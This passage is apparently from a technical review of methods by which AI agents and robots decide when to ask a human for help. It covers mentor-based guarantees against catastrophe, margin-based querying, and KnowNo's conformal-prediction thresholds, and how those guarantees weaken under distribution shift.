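The constant $L$ limits how quickly the risk can change as one case $x'$ turns into another.

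This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the possible cases into many small sections, and the agent can't use an answer in one section to learn about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, $L$ is 1, and the agent makes 1,000 queries in a million steps. It must guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, so over a million steps the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

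The result is better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent then asks at random at a low rate and uses the answers to favour policies that match the mentor. It also asks before taking any action that the mentor has not chosen in a sufficiently similar case. Learning from the random queries keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. Both the query rate and the extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor, tend to zero as the agent's planned lifetime gets longer.

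The similarity check can catch mistakes that EIG misses. In the earlier invoice example, the system pays a fraudster because both of its hypotheses ignore the sender. If its measure of distance includes the sender, an invoice from an unknown sender may be far from every answered case, in which case the system asks. But if the measure comes from a network that ignores senders, the check can't tell the fraudulent invoice from a genuine one.

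*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and acts separately, so an agent that falls into a permanent trap the mentor avoids can't count as successful. The paper proves that the average reward lost per step, relative to the mentor, and the rate of queries both tend to zero.

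How fast queries decline depends on the number of features, $n$, that describe a case. The limit on queries grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps. Ignoring constant factors, the limit over a million steps allows queries in 3% of steps with one feature, 53% with ten, and 93% with 100. Plaut and colleagues call the limit "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large, and suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce it considerably. They also acknowledge that their algorithm needs perfect distances between cases, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Building such a detector remains a major open problem.

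All these guarantees are relative to a mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor's safety record. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor and must choose between following a given policy and doing nothing. This agent can't ask for help, so it has to rely on caution when inputs are unfamiliar.

### Asking only when the choice could change

An unfamiliar case may still have an obvious answer. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the learner's uncertainty with its margin, the gap between the probabilities of its best and second-best actions. The uncertainty is the greatest distance between the current model's prediction and that of any other model that fits the past answers nearly as well. In the simplest version, the learner asks when the margin is at most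 twice this distance. If the best action has a probability of 60% and the next has 30%, the margin is 0.3, so the learner asks if the distance is 0.2 but acts alone if it is 0.1.

They prove limits on both mistakes and queries, even when the expert's answers are noisy. The limit on queries allows one each time the expert has no clear favourite, and more if the class of models is complex. They also show that, for imitation over many steps, the data needed to learn from a noisy expert's recorded demonstrations alone can grow exponentially with the length of the task. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, their method performed as well as learners that didn't choose their queries, and it made far fewer queries.

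These limits assume that the expert's true model is in the class and that the learner can search the whole class for the greatest disagreement. An ensemble gives only the greatest disagreement among its own members, which is usually too small. A version that uses an ensemble would therefore ask too rarely, for the same reason as an EIG rule.

### Thresholds tested on real answers

In conformal prediction, a designer uses a set of cases with known answers to find a threshold that achieves a chosen success rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use it in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. For example, someone might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

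1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives a confidence score to each option.
3. The system keeps every option whose score is above a threshold.
4. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a human to choose.

The threshold comes from about 400 calibration cases. The designer ranks these cases by the score of the correct option, from highest to lowest. For a target of 85%, the threshold is the 341st score. A new case from the same source is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 places in this ranking, so the chance that its correct option reaches the threshold is at least 341 in 401, or just over 85%. Ren and colleagues make the target slightly stricter so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

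This argument does not require accurate scores. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that strongly favoured the options labelled D and E, the system still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. Inaccurate scores made the system less efficient without lowering its success rate, which is what Cohen expected from approximations of EIG.

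One of their comparisons also shows how an ensemble can fail. They gave the model 20 different prompts and estimated each option's probability from how often the model chose it. Sometimes the model never chose the correct option, so its estimated probability was zero and lowering the threshold for asking couldn't bring it back into consideration.

KnowNo also handles tasks with several steps, by calibrating on the lowest score that a correct option receives at any step. When a robot arm sorted food according to a person's tastes, the target success rate was 75%. The plans were right in 76% of trials with KnowNo, compared with 41% when the robot never asked for help. With KnowNo, the robot asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

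The guarantee has limits even when the data match. It covers the plan but not its execution. In the kitchen tests, 87% of the plans were right, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee also holds only if people answer faithfully. Because it is an average, the allowed 15% of failures could include all the most dangerous cases. A designer could set a stricter target, but a one-in-a-million failure rate would need at least 999,999 calibration cases before the threshold could exclude any option.

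### When the cases change

The ranking argument fails if new cases come from a different source. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) points out that the success rate falls below its target if harder cases become more common. Suppose 90% of calibration cases are easy and 10% are hard, and the threshold excludes the correct option in 10% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones. The overall failure rate is 15%. If half of the new cases are hard, the failure rate rises to 35%, even though the threshold and the network are the same.

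Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, note that the condition is hard to verify and that real data often violate it. In robotics, for example, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changing surroundings, operators' behaviour, worn parts and drifting sensors as reasons why the guarantee doesn't strictly hold after deployment. Its thresholds are set using only successful runs, so they limit how often the system raises a false alarm but not how many failures it misses.

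The remedies need information about the change. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a method that gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. In the example above, each hard case would get a weight of 5 and each easy case a weight of 5/9. This works if the designer can estimate how common each kind of case has become, but it can't help with a kind of case that was absent from the calibration data.

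In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) use the network's own guesses as labels for the new cases and then adjust the threshold. In tests on image classifiers, this reduced the loss of reliability but left more options in the set, so a robot using it would ask more often. Their guarantees assume a limit on how far the data have shifted.

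Another approach, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the threshold as errors come in. But a system that acts alone doesn't find out about its errors unless people label a random sample of its cases. Suppose the system handles 1,000 cases a day, people label a random 1% of them, and the failure rate rises from 15% to 35%. Detecting the change would usually take about 30 labels, or three days. By then, the system would have made about 600 more mistakes than its designer allowed for.
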